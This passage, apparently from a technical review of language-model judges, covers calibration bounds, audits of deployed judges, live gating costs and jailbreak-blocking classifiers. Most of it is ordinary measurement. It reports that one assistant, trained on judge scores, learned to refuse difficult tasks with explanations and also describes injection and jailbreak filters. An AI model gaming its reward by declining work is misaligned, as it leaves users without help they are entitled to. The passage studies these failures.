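Badshah and colleagues run the judge on both orders of the two answers and average the probabilities, so confidence is lower when the verdict changes with the order. For a 10% target error rate, each correct accepted verdict in the calibration set adds 0.1 to a total and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. They choose the loosest confidence cut-off that gives a total of at least 1. Ten correct verdicts and no errors are enough, while a 95% Clopper–Pearson bound would require 29.

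The rule needs fewer labels because it aims to limit the average error rate over many possible calibration sets, so the error rate with one company's calibration set may be above the limit. For one judge trained to compare answers, the error on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% across splits with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so nearly half of the splits probably exceeded 10%.

Even the average bound can't hold exactly for every judge. Suppose a judge is wrong 11% of the time and its uncertainty score is random noise. Every cut-off then gives an error rate of 11%, so the judge can meet a 10% target only by always abstaining. But there is a 31% chance (0.89¹⁰) that its ten least uncertain calibration verdicts are all correct, and the rule would then accept verdicts from it.

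Loosening the cut-off can raise or lower the budget. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the standard proof for small samples requires the loss to move in one direction, and instead gives a guarantee that holds only as the calibration set becomes very large. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the possible excess over the target grows only logarithmically with the number of cut-offs and shrinks as the calibration set grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) puts the excess at roughly 1/√n for n calibration cases if the owners choose from a fixed grid of cut-offs. With about 1,000 calibration cases, the excess may be too small to notice. In the main tests of SCOPE, average errors were between 9.7% and 9.9%.

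Coverage in those tests depended heavily on the benchmark. At the 10% target, Qwen2.5-32B decided 50% of the pairs on MT-Bench and 98% on RewardBench, where it was wrong only 11% of the time even without abstaining. On the harder JudgeBench pairs, two smaller judges decided 2% and 11%. Badshah and colleagues report up to three times the coverage of Jung and colleagues' method on MT-Bench, but the comparison is uneven because their version of the older method used a confidence score with only three levels, and because Jung and colleagues' method gives a stronger guarantee.

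Both methods have so far dealt with pairs of answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to larger sets, but a live gate usually has only one answer to judge.

### How many labels a bound needs

If a judge makes no errors on m accepted cases, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/m). For 95% confidence that the error rate is under 5%, m must be at least 59. Each error in the sample raises the number:

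| Errors among accepted verdicts | Accepted cases for a 10% bound | For a 5% bound | For a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These counts include only accepted cases, so a judge that decides half of its cases needs about twice as many labels. The counts also grow quickly when the judge's error rate is close to the target. If 4% of its accepted verdicts are wrong, confirming that the rate is under 5% takes more than 1,300 accepted cases.

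With a smaller calibration set, the judge has to abstain more often. In the TriviaQA tests, cutting the set from 1,000 cases to 200 reduced coverage at the 10% target from 63% to 38%.

Mistakes in the labels have a similar effect. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels at random, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 15%. With 10% reversed, it fell to 2%. The error rate stayed below the target because random mistakes make the judge look worse than it is. Consistent mistakes can make it look better than it is. For example, if the specialist and the judge both apply the same non-existent refund rule, the calibration set counts the judge's error as a correct verdict.

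### Verdict errors and missed failures

All of these methods limit the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. A gate's owners usually care more about the share of failures that get through. These two shares can be very different when failures are rare.

Suppose 1% of the chatbot's outputs are failures and a judge passes everything with complete confidence. It catches none of the failures, but only 1% of its verdicts are wrong, so it meets a 5% error target without abstaining. The airline could certify this judge, because it would make about 10 errors in a random calibration set of 1,000 outputs, which gives an upper bound of 1.7% on its error rate.

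To limit missed failures, the airline has to apply the bound to labelled failures only. It needs at least 59 labelled failures, and the judge must catch all of them, for the airline to be 95% confident that the judge misses no more than 5% of failures. At a base rate of 1%, finding 59 failures takes about 5,900 random outputs. If the judge misses one, the airline needs 93 failures and about 9,300 outputs. The original refund judge missed 10 of 40 failures, so the airline can be 95% confident only that this judge misses no more than about 39% of failures.

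Failures that the judge has already flagged can't replace this random sample. Customer complaints can't replace it either, because customers may never notice a plausible wrong answer.

Jawad and colleagues calculate this kind of bound for judges that block prompt injections, which are texts written to make a language model ignore its instructions. Their judges return only "block" or "allow", so there is no score on which to set a cut-off. They generate many versions of the judge's prompt instead, keep those whose upper bound on missed attacks is within the target, and choose the one that lets through the most harmless inputs. These are the results for GPT-5.4 mini on attacks hidden in documents, at 90% confidence:

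| Target for missed attacks | Attacks missed in the test | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 22% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% |

A general-purpose judge can therefore meet a limit on missed failures, but here it also blocks many harmless inputs. With the prompt in the first row, if 1% of inputs were attacks, about 96% of the blocked inputs would be harmless. These results come from the more elaborate of two methods, which rewrites prompts in response to earlier test results. The simpler method uses 20 prompts written in advance, and in four of twelve settings none of them could be certified.

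Owners can bound false alarms in the same way, with much less effort, because acceptable outputs are easy to find. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that screen emails. With Claude Sonnet 4, the false-alarm rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, while recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of emails were malicious, precision would rise from 32% to 69%.

Ideally, a live gate would limit both rates, but Jawad and colleagues describe controlling them together as an open problem. Abstention can help by sending doubtful replies to people, but only if the judge has low confidence in the verdicts it gets wrong. A judge without the fare rules may be very confident that the bereavement answer is correct.

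### When traffic no longer resembles the calibration set

Every bound in this section assumes that future cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Badshah and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by choosing the cut-off on one benchmark and applying it to another. When they calibrated on the easy RewardBench pairs and tested on MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, error rates were between 15% and 20%, although the target was 10%. In the other direction, error rates stayed between 3.5% and 6.7%, and the judge abstained more than necessary.

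A change in the base rate alone can invalidate a bound, because it changes the chance that a verdict is right, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* points out. For the judge with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, 31% of flags are wrong on a calibration set where 20% of outputs are failures, but 92% are wrong in live traffic where 1% are. Bounds on the rates of missed failures and false alarms stay valid when the base rate changes, because each covers only one kind of output. They still fail if the failures themselves change, for example when a new fare type leads to a new kind of mistake.

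Some changes after calibration do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The judges still met the target in more than 90% of splits, which is encouraging for a company that updates its chatbot. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its web searches after about three months. Many of the pages had changed, but average errors stayed within the targets. The questions, answers and judge were the same, so this tested only drift in the search results.

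Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested harder changes with two small Qwen models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a news story or the purpose of a customer's message. They calibrated the models on some tasks and ran 27 tests on changed ones, including new subjects, different base rates and reworded options. With a 10% target, these are the numbers of tests in which the error rate was too high:

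| Method | Smaller model (0.6 billion parameters) | Larger model (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the highest option probability | 15 | 5 |
| Cut-off on a trained uncertainty score | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter of two cut-offs, from familiar and from unfamiliar tasks | 3 | 2 |

The first two methods used the same Clopper–Pearson procedure, so the better uncertainty score accounts for the difference. On some of the new tasks, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no cut-off could have helped it much. With a 5% error target, methods calibrated only on familiar tasks almost always abstained on everything, so they met the target but weren't useful.

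The stricter cut-off reduced the larger model's coverage of the changed tasks to 53%, from 60% with the system Saeed and colleagues had designed. They found this cut-off only after looking at the results, so it needs a fresh test. Their original design measured how far each input was from familiar ones and used a stricter cut-off for the distant ones, but this adjustment made almost no difference.

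Alarms can at least warn the owners that a bound may be out of date. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model chose each option with how often it had chosen it before. This comparison detected 95% to 99% of the changes in base rate, which alarms based on confidence or input text missed. The airline could monitor the share of replies its judge flags in the same way. But a new kind of failure that the judge always passes would not change that share enough to set off an alarm.

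No method can guarantee an error rate under an unanticipated change, so owners have to label new cases and recalibrate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* requires this after any change to the task, the judge or the model it judges. Each time, the airline needs 59 newly labelled accepted verdicts, all correct, to renew a 5% bound on wrong verdicts, and about 5,900 new random replies to renew a 5% bound on missed failures.

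## Audits of judges in deployed products

Developers who described their own products' evaluation systems in 2026 reported two failures that a benchmark score cannot predict: a judge that started marking nine out of ten replies as failures, and a gate that never used its judge's verdicts. These audits show how judges go wrong in practice, but none is independent, because the people who ran each judge also checked it.

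### MagicSchool's unconfirmed flags

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners and chatbots for students. In September 2026, *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* described the company's offline monitor, which runs 21 judges on test cases and samples of real traffic. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as a false factual claim or undeserved praise, and returns pass or fail with a reason. Analysts read the flags and decide whether the product needs changing. A separate system moderates conversations in real time.

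Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and returned 140,000 fails. The team then had a second language model re-examine every fail. It did not confirm 94% of them, which left about 8,400 confirmed fails. The second model can also be wrong, so the 94% is a disagreement rate, not a false-alarm rate. The team rechecked only fails, so the audit can't show how many failures the judges missed.

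The team now runs some judges up to five times on the same response and flags the response only if it fails every run. The runs stop at the first pass, so most responses still need about one call. Responses with mixed verdicts go to a lower-priority list.

The second change was to choose a model for each judge separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team used before the changes, still handles most questions of tone and teaching. GPT-5.4 now mainly checks structure and mathematics, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 runs one judge.

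The third was to narrow the rubrics. Depending on the judge, a failure now has to be unambiguous or dominate the response, or the judge has to assess the response as a whole instead of failing it over a single checklist item.

The sycophancy rubric combines all of these edits. The old version listed four triggers, and any one of them was enough for a fail. One trigger was three or more phrases of strong praise in a short span. It caught feedback that praised a student's work for good reasons and also corrected it, such as "Your paragraph correctly identifies both causes; let's sharpen the second". Under the new rubric, a response fails only if four conditions all hold:

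- The judge can quote the problem.
- The problem is clear on a careful first reading.
- Flattery is the main substance of the response.
- The response fits one of the original triggers, some of them now stricter.

The praise trigger now requires at least five phrases of praise that visibly crowd out the teaching. If the judge has to go through the response sentence by sentence to find five, it must pass the response.

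To measure the effect, the team used a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, most of them borderline or acceptable, and 570 synthetic severe cases with obvious failures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the benchmark | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures among the flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe cases caught, range across the 21 judges | 73–100% | 100% |

Two judges had produced 61% of the original flags. The judge for shallow answers flagged 55% of the benchmark, and the judge for AI-style writing flagged 44%. After the changes, the first flagged three cases and the second flagged one. The sycophancy judge had produced only about eight of the original flags.

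### How far the MagicSchool figures go

Confirmed failures rose from 24 to 43, so either the old judges missed at least 19 of them or the first audit wrongly dismissed some. The second explanation is possible because the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier 4,002 flags, but reviewed all 88 later flags by hand.

The team also gives conflicting accounts of the 20 flags from the judge for incomplete answers. The main text treats all 20 as false alarms, while the caption of a results table describes them as confirmed failures. Only the first account fits the reported total of 43 confirmed failures, because the judges for malformed and truncated responses found 30, and another 20 would make 50. That leaves at most 13 confirmed failures that involved anything other than malformed or truncated responses.

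The team chose its rubrics and models by their results on the same benchmark it used to report the improvement, so precision on new cases may be lower. The perfect score on severe cases is also partly a result of selection. For the most serious kinds of failure, the team deployed only judges that caught every severe case, and it had kept only cases that several language models agreed were failures. Some judges were tested on few severe cases, and one that caught 12 out of 12 could have a true rate as low as 73.5%. The severe cases also can't be used to estimate recall on real traffic, where failures may be subtler.

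Nobody tested the three changes separately, but the team's logs suggest that the rubric edits contributed most to the higher precision. For three judges, flagging only when three runs agreed reduced flags by about 40%. If the flags had been random errors, the two extra runs would have removed nearly all of them, but about 60% recurred in both.

The new rule passes a response if even one run is lenient. The team accepts this risk in a monitor that saves analysts' time, but says the rule would not suit front-line moderation.

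### When the judge model changes

One of MagicSchool's false alarms came from a model upgrade rather than a problem with its rubrics. After a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a single day. The team had to investigate to be sure that the judge had changed, not the product. If the judge had been gating live replies, the upgrade would have blocked almost nine out of ten of them until someone intervened.

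Other judges have shifted by similar amounts in controlled tests. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had several versions of the same models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share of favourable ratings was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6 using the same prompt, and no paper went from unfavourable to favourable. On a smaller set, adding to the prompt that about 30% of papers are accepted did not narrow the gap, which was 68 points without that information and 79 points with it.

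The two versions still ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another 57 papers, so the new version could still help to compare papers. But with the old cut-off, it would reject far more of them. Guo concludes that owners need to recheck every cut-off against human decisions for each model version.

A newer version of a judge can be more lenient than the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models on machine-learning research proposals, and found that the new Qwen was more lenient. The new Mistral still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, but it gave 93% of them the same score, which makes a cut-off useless.

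They suggest testing a new judge on about 50 stored items, with around 200 calls in total, before switching. The right response depends on what has changed:

| Change in the scores | What the owners should do |
|---|---|
| Most items get the same score | Do not deploy the new judge |
| The order of the items changes | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
| Only the general level changes | Refit the scores on the stored items |

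Zhang and Yang set the exact limits for these diagnoses after seeing much of their data. They found that two later model changes fitted the scheme, but they did not test it on a model change in a deployed product.

Stored items are also useful after deployment. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labeled items. Since the items don't change, any shift in their scores must come from the judge. With such a set, MagicSchool could have traced the sudden drop to the judge without first investigating the product.

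### The judge that invented a rule

In a second case from September 2026, the judge acted as a gate because its verdict decided what entered a dataset. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, examined a system that writes questions about a telecom customer table and pairs each with a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. The pairs are used in automated tests, training data for in-house models, and an analysts' tool with about 30 daily users.

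The pipeline has four stages. A language model writes a question, and three others each write a query to answer it. If at least two queries return the same rows, the question moves on. Otherwise, the models debate for up to two rounds. Finally, a judge reads the question, the query, a description of the table and the first ten rows of the result, and decides whether the query answers the question. The original judge was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

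Analysts noticed that the judge was rejecting plausible queries for reasons that fell apart on inspection. Two of the researchers then labelled 234 questions, most of which the judge had flagged. Their published rates correspond to these counts:

| | People: wrong query | People: correct query |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 36 | 148 |
| Judge passes | 6 | 44 |

The judge flagged 86% of the wrong queries but also 77% of the correct ones. Its kappa was 0.04, which is close to chance agreement.

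Liu and colleagues attribute 98 of the 148 false alarms to one mistake. A column in the table contains the letters A to E, the letter z and blanks. E and z are valid codes for "other" and "not provided", but the judge treated only A to D as valid. It flagged the query for including "invalid grades" when the results contained E, z or a blank, even though the question did not require leaving them out.

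The exact share is uncertain. The second coder was gpt-4o-mini, the model under audit, and it identified this mistake in only 68% of the 98 cases.

### Enriched and random samples

On 200 other questions, the same judge had a kappa of 0.42. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the questions, as the refund judge from earlier can show. It flagged 50 of 200 answers. Suppose an auditor labels all 50 flagged answers but only 15 of the 150 that the judge passed. If those 15 are typical, the sample contains 30 correct flags, 20 false alarms, 1 missed failure and 14 correct passes:

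| | All 200 answers | Enriched sample of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 75% | 97% |
| False-alarm rate | 12.5% | 59% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.37 |

The enriched sample makes the judge look much better at catching failures and much worse at passing good answers. Precision is correct in both columns because the auditor labelled every flag. Counting each passed answer ten times, as in the airline's labelling plan, corrects the other figures.

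*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested this kind of correction for algorithms that classify patients from their health records. Estimates that ignored the unequal sampling were substantially biased, and accounting for it removed nearly all the bias.

An enriched sample is still the quickest way to find out why a judge raises false alarms. The invented grade rule showed up in the 234 questions, but the 77% false-alarm rate measured on them does not apply to ordinary questions.

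The kappa of 0.42 also needs caution, because Liu and colleagues seem to have sampled the 200 questions by verdict, although they describe them as a uniform random sample. A newer judge, Qwen, had flagged exactly 40 of the 200. It flagged only about 10% of the pool, so a random sample would contain about 21 flagged questions. The other two verdicts also have round totals, 140 and 20, and the researchers later reweight the three groups.

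About 18% of the queries in each sample were wrong, compared with an estimated 9% of the pool. A difference in base rates therefore can't explain the gap between the two kappas. The more likely cause is the large number of the old judge's disputed flags in the first sample.

### Four prompts and three replacement models

The researchers first tried to repair gpt-4o-mini by changing its prompt, and tested each version on the enriched sample:

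| Prompt | Kappa | False-alarm rate | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 77% | 14% |
| Reason step by step | 0.32 | 4% | 71% |
| Rubric that forbids invented requirements | 0.33 | 11% | 58% |
| Leave out the result rows | 0.37 | 7% | 60% |
| Flag only violations of a stated constraint | 0.23 | 7% | 74% |

Leaving out the rows fixed 93 of the 98 invented-grade cases, because the prompt no longer contained the letters that had misled the judge. But with each of the four new prompts, the judge missed more than half of the wrong queries. A team that counted only false alarms would have considered all four prompts successful. Recall minus the false-alarm rate rose from 0.09 to between 0.19 and 0.33, so the judge became somewhat better at separating correct queries from wrong ones, but the larger change was that it now flagged too few queries instead of too many.

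Prompt changes apparently achieved more at Shopify. *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* reports that the changes raised the kappa of judges for Sidekick, the company's assistant for merchants, from 0.02 to 0.61, compared with 0.69 among human experts. The labels came from real conversations, but Shopify gives no sample size or error rates and does not mention a held-out test. The improved judges still had exploitable gaps. When Shopify trained Sidekick on judge scores, the model learned to explain why it could not help instead of attempting difficult tasks.

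Replacing the model worked better than rewriting the prompt in the SQL pipeline. All four judges in this table used the same prompt:

| Judge | Kappa, enriched sample | Kappa, second sample | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

Qwen is an open model that the company can run on its own hardware, which makes it cheaper than the judge it replaced. On 96 questions where Qwen and Opus disagreed, the human labels matched Qwen 57 times and Opus 39 times. This sample is too small to establish which model is better, but the company chose Qwen for routine work because of the large price difference.

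In the second sample, 36 of Qwen's 40 flags were correct, and none of the 160 queries it passed was wrong. In the enriched sample, which was harder, the kappas and false-alarm rates imply that Qwen and Opus each missed roughly a third of the wrong queries.

Good results on one database may not carry over to another. Opus had a false-alarm rate of 7.5% on a public set of questions about banking data, compared with 1.6% on the telecom questions. For gpt-5.4-mini, the rates were 17% and 4.7%. Liu and colleagues therefore label a new set and repeat the audit whenever the table's structure or the judge model changes.

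### One weak judge and three strong ones

The researchers also combined gpt-4o-mini with gpt-5.4-mini, but both combinations had a lower kappa than the 0.63 of gpt-5.4-mini alone. When both judges had to flag a query, kappa was 0.57, because gpt-5.4-mini raised few false alarms to remove and gpt-4o-mini missed some of the queries it had flagged correctly. When a flag from either judge was enough, kappa fell to 0.07, because the result included all of gpt-4o-mini's false alarms. The two judges disagreed on 154 queries, and gpt-5.4-mini was right on 142 of them.

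Three strong judges, gpt-5.4-mini, Qwen and Opus, did better:

| Method | Kappa | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 0.72 | 100% |
| Majority of the three strong judges | 0.73 | 100% |
| Three strong judges, with disagreements referred to people | 0.79 | 89.7% |
| All four judges, with disagreements referred to people | 0.83 | 29.0% |

The majority vote was hardly better than Qwen alone. Kappa reached 0.79 only because the judges left 24 of the 234 queries to people, so that figure covers easier cases than the full-coverage figures do. Adding gpt-4o-mini sent most of the work to people because it often disagreed with the other judges. Referral also can't catch errors that all the judges share.

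Liu and colleagues suggest testing a judge before adding it to a panel by labeling the cases where it disagrees with an existing member and counting how often each is right. A result of 142 to 12 means the weaker judge adds mostly noise. The result was 12 to 7 between gpt-5.4-mini and Qwen, which suggests that their disagreements are difficult cases that a person should review.

The company now uses the three strong judges for high-stakes runs. They cost about $31 per 1,000 questions before human review, roughly 300 times as much as Qwen alone.

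### Two repairs without training

Neither company trained an evaluator. MagicSchool mainly changed its judges' criteria, while the SQL team got most of its improvement from a better general-purpose model. Qwen reached 0.72 with the original prompt, while gpt-4o-mini got no higher than 0.37 with any of the four new prompts.

The evidence for the SQL repair is stronger than MagicSchool's. People labelled both correct and incorrect queries without regard to the new judge's verdicts, so a judge could not score well just by flagging fewer queries. MagicSchool labelled only the cases that its judges flagged, so the judges may have gained precision by missing more failures, which nobody counted. The SQL labels were also checked by an outside annotator, who relabelled all 234 cases without seeing the researchers' labels or the judges' verdicts and agreed with the researchers at a kappa of 0.85.

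The SQL result supports the view that a strong general model can be enough if it is checked against local labels. It doesn't show that such a model beats a trained evaluator, because the researchers did not test one. The task also suited a general model, because the judge received most of the information it needed: the question, the query and a description of the table.

### When the human labels are wrong

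An audit can also make a judge look worse than it is. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a bank's referral programme. A GPT-5.5 judge checked 1,025 answers for unsupported claims and broken rules, and the paper compares the judge's verdicts with labels from the support-quality team. Three to five people reviewed each answer, and it counted as a failure if any of them flagged it.

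The judge had a precision of 83% and a recall of 74%, but a kappa of only 0.38. The precision looks high because about 69% of the answers counted as failures. The same figures imply that the judge flagged 34% of the acceptable answers, so if failures were rare, most of its flags would be wrong.

The researchers then reviewed all 291 disagreements between the judge and the people:

| Cause of the disagreement | Answers |
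|---|---|
| The judge missed a real error | 103 |
| The labelling software had corrupted currency symbols, and people flagged them | 70 |
| The judge flagged an unsupported but harmless addition | 67 |
| People missed that the answer left out required information | 40 |
| Other | 11 |

In 110 cases, the human label was wrong by the judge's rubric. With these labels corrected and the judge unchanged, kappa rose to 0.62, recall was 83% and the false-alarm rate was 19%. The review did not cover answers that both the judge and the human labelers had passed, so it could not find any failures that both missed. The judge also missed 103 real errors, which correcting the labels cannot fix.

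Stoianov and colleagues also had four models judge two versions of the agent:

| Judge | Earlier version flagged | Final version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.5% | 1.5% |

All four judges rated the final version as better. But if a release gate required fewer than 5% of answers to be flagged, that version would pass with only two of the judges. The company used its judge to shortlist versions and relied on online tests and expert reviewers for the final decision. The reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments, below the company's limit of 5%.

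### A gate that never read the verdicts

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, audited an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The LLM judge used as a gate flagged nothing in 100 simulated conversations, while human review found 23 defects. In an earlier batch, it had caught two of nine recurring problems. Many of the defects were visible only across several messages. For example, a customer might mention a dairy allergy after filling the cart and then ask to confirm the order. To check the agent's response, a reviewer has to compare the allergy with what is already in the cart.

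In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the cart, but the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

The gate ignored these scores. It stopped a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or failed a hard-coded check. Its recall of zero on the 23 defects therefore comes from a fault in how the developers connected the system, and is weak evidence of how well the judge can detect defects.

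Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and letting them stop a conversation. This could cause many false alarms. Two annotators labelled a separate sample of 80 conversations and between them found defects in 16 (20%), while the judge had recorded suspected bugs in 125 of its 220 (57%). If the two sets are comparable, most of the judge's suspected bugs were in conversations that people would have accepted. The developers would have to label a sample of those 125 conversations before letting the judge block anything.

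## Evaluators that act on live traffic

When a gate acts on its judge's verdicts, the customer has to wait for the judge, and nobody can review a flag before it takes effect. The company also pays for a verdict on every reply. Few developers have published results from such gates, and most of these developers run safety filters, which look for dangerous content rather than wrong answers.

### Delay, cost and missing verdicts

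A judge that scores whole replies can't start until the chatbot has finished writing, so the software has to hold back text it could otherwise show word by word. Galileo's limit of 50–200 milliseconds for an unnoticeable check leaves little time for a judge that writes out its reasons before scoring. Scoring a reply several times need not multiply the delay, because a provider can generate the scores at once, but it does raise the cost.

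Lail and Markham put the cost of scoring four answers with GPT-5.4 at $0.0133 for one score each and $0.0663 for eight, at the prices of April 2026. Scaled up to a million answers, their figures are:

| Judge | Scores per answer | Cost per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | $3,300 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | $16,600 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | $3,800 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | $1,500 |

The judge read only about 576 tokens (word fragments) per call in these tests. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so each single score cost about $0.0014 for reading and $0.0019 for writing. If the airline's judge had to read 5,000 tokens of conversation and fare rules for each reply, scoring a million replies would cost about $14,400 with one score each and $27,600 with eight. Eight scores would cost less than twice as much as one because the provider charges for the prompt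 only once.

The airline could easily afford this. If 1% of its refund answers are wrong and each wrong one costs $800, a million ungated answers cost it $8 million. The price of judging matters more for a free assistant whose mistakes rarely cost anyone money.

Judges also sometimes fail to return a verdict. In Lail and Markham's baseline, 24 of the 1,753 questions (1.4%) have no result, and the provider's content filter blocked some of the prompts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public test of safeguards in which an automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question.

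A gate needs a rule for these cases and for timeouts. If it blocks every reply that gets no verdict, a 1.4% failure rate alone exceeds the 0.9% false-alarm rate needed for 50% precision at a 1% base rate. If it passes those replies, as LiteLLM does, they go out unchecked. A content filter is most likely to refuse sensitive text, so the unchecked replies may include a disproportionate share of those that most need checking.

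According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI sometimes avoids making users wait by running its internal checking model, Safety Reasoner, while they are already reading. OpenAI can still intervene if the model finds something unsafe. This works like a very fast offline monitor and could stop a long conversation from getting worse.

### A relevance gate at Meta

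On Threads, Meta's social network, users can write requests such as "more NBA news" or "less politics" to change what appears in their feed. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes the system behind this feature. A language model turns the request into a search plan, which the software stores and reruns as new posts arrive, so this slow step doesn't repeat each time the feed refreshes. An LLM judge labels posts as Relevant, Partial or Irrelevant to the request, and a gate admits only the Relevant ones.

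To audit the gate, Wang and colleagues sampled 300 request-post pairs from 48,876 that the judge had labelled in July 2026. Three people rated each pair without seeing the judge's label, and another rater settled disagreements. The human raters agreed with the judge on 84 of the 89 usable pairs it had labelled Relevant (94.4%, 95% interval 88.8% to 98.9%) and rated the other five Partial.

Wang and colleagues call this figure precision, but it describes the posts that the gate admits. For the refund judge, precision described the answers that it flagged. The audit allows a rough estimate of that figure too, because people also rated posts that the gate would reject. They found 76 of about 120 Partial posts and 16 of about 90 Irrelevant ones to be relevant. Scaled up to all 48,876 pairs, the results are approximately:

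| | People: not fully relevant | People: relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Gate rejects | 6,900 | 9,400 |
| Gate admits | 1,800 | 30,700 |

The gate admits about 67% of the posts. It rejects 79% of those that are not fully relevant, but also nearly a quarter of the relevant ones. Only 42% of its rejections are correct. Wang and colleagues accept the wrong rejections because losing a relevant post mainly reduces the choice of posts, whereas admitting an irrelevant one can lead to repeated unwanted posts. A feed can also replace a rejected post with another, while a refund chatbot has usually written only one reply and has nothing to send in its place.

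The 94.4% is also less certain than its interval suggests. Two raters gave the same label only 68% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.25. The additional rater decided 178 of the 296 usable pairs. When Wang and colleagues averaged the original votes instead, the figure fell to 85.6%. They also chose this measure and cut-off after looking at the labels.

The audit also does not show the strict gate operating in the feed. In a separate experiment from the same week, about a third of the judged posts that reached users were labeled Partial or Irrelevant, and many other posts that reached users had no label. The 94.4% therefore describes what the gate would admit if Threads applied it throughout the feed.

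That experiment compared the standard source of posts with a slower one, in which a language model reordered the candidates. The judge labelled 2.8% of the slower source's posts as Irrelevant, compared with 4.8% of the standard source's. But the slower source supplied only 3,770 posts, compared with 50,922 from the standard source, because of its extra cost and delay. When the researchers compared posts within the same session, the difference shrank to 0.3 percentage points, which could be chance.

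Wang and colleagues validate the judge's model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and cut-off together, because changing any of them can change the verdicts. Their audit had covered only the three labels, so when they used scores from 0 to 1 with a cut-off of 0.8 in an offline test, they did not claim 94.4% precision for the posts above the cut-off. Eight of the 100 requests in that test produced malformed judge output, which is another source of missing verdicts.

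Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* similarly describes judges as software modules that the company's engineers calibrate, test and version. The airline can recalculate both error rates from its existing scores if it moves its cut-off, but it has to run the judge on the labelled replies again if it rewords the prompt.

### Cheap screening before a stronger check

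Safety filters have much lower published false-alarm rates. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers try to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the classifiers reduced their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which could be due to chance.

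Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor with two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula that uses the chatbot's activations, the internal numbers it computes anyway as it writes:

chance of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations at one point in the text, w and b are the weights and constant learned in training, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. On a 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. The researchers average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single spike does not cut off a harmless reply.

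When the probe's averaged score is high enough, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of both scores to decide whether to flag it. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because most lead only to a little extra computation.

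Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

| Design | Computation relative to the first design | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
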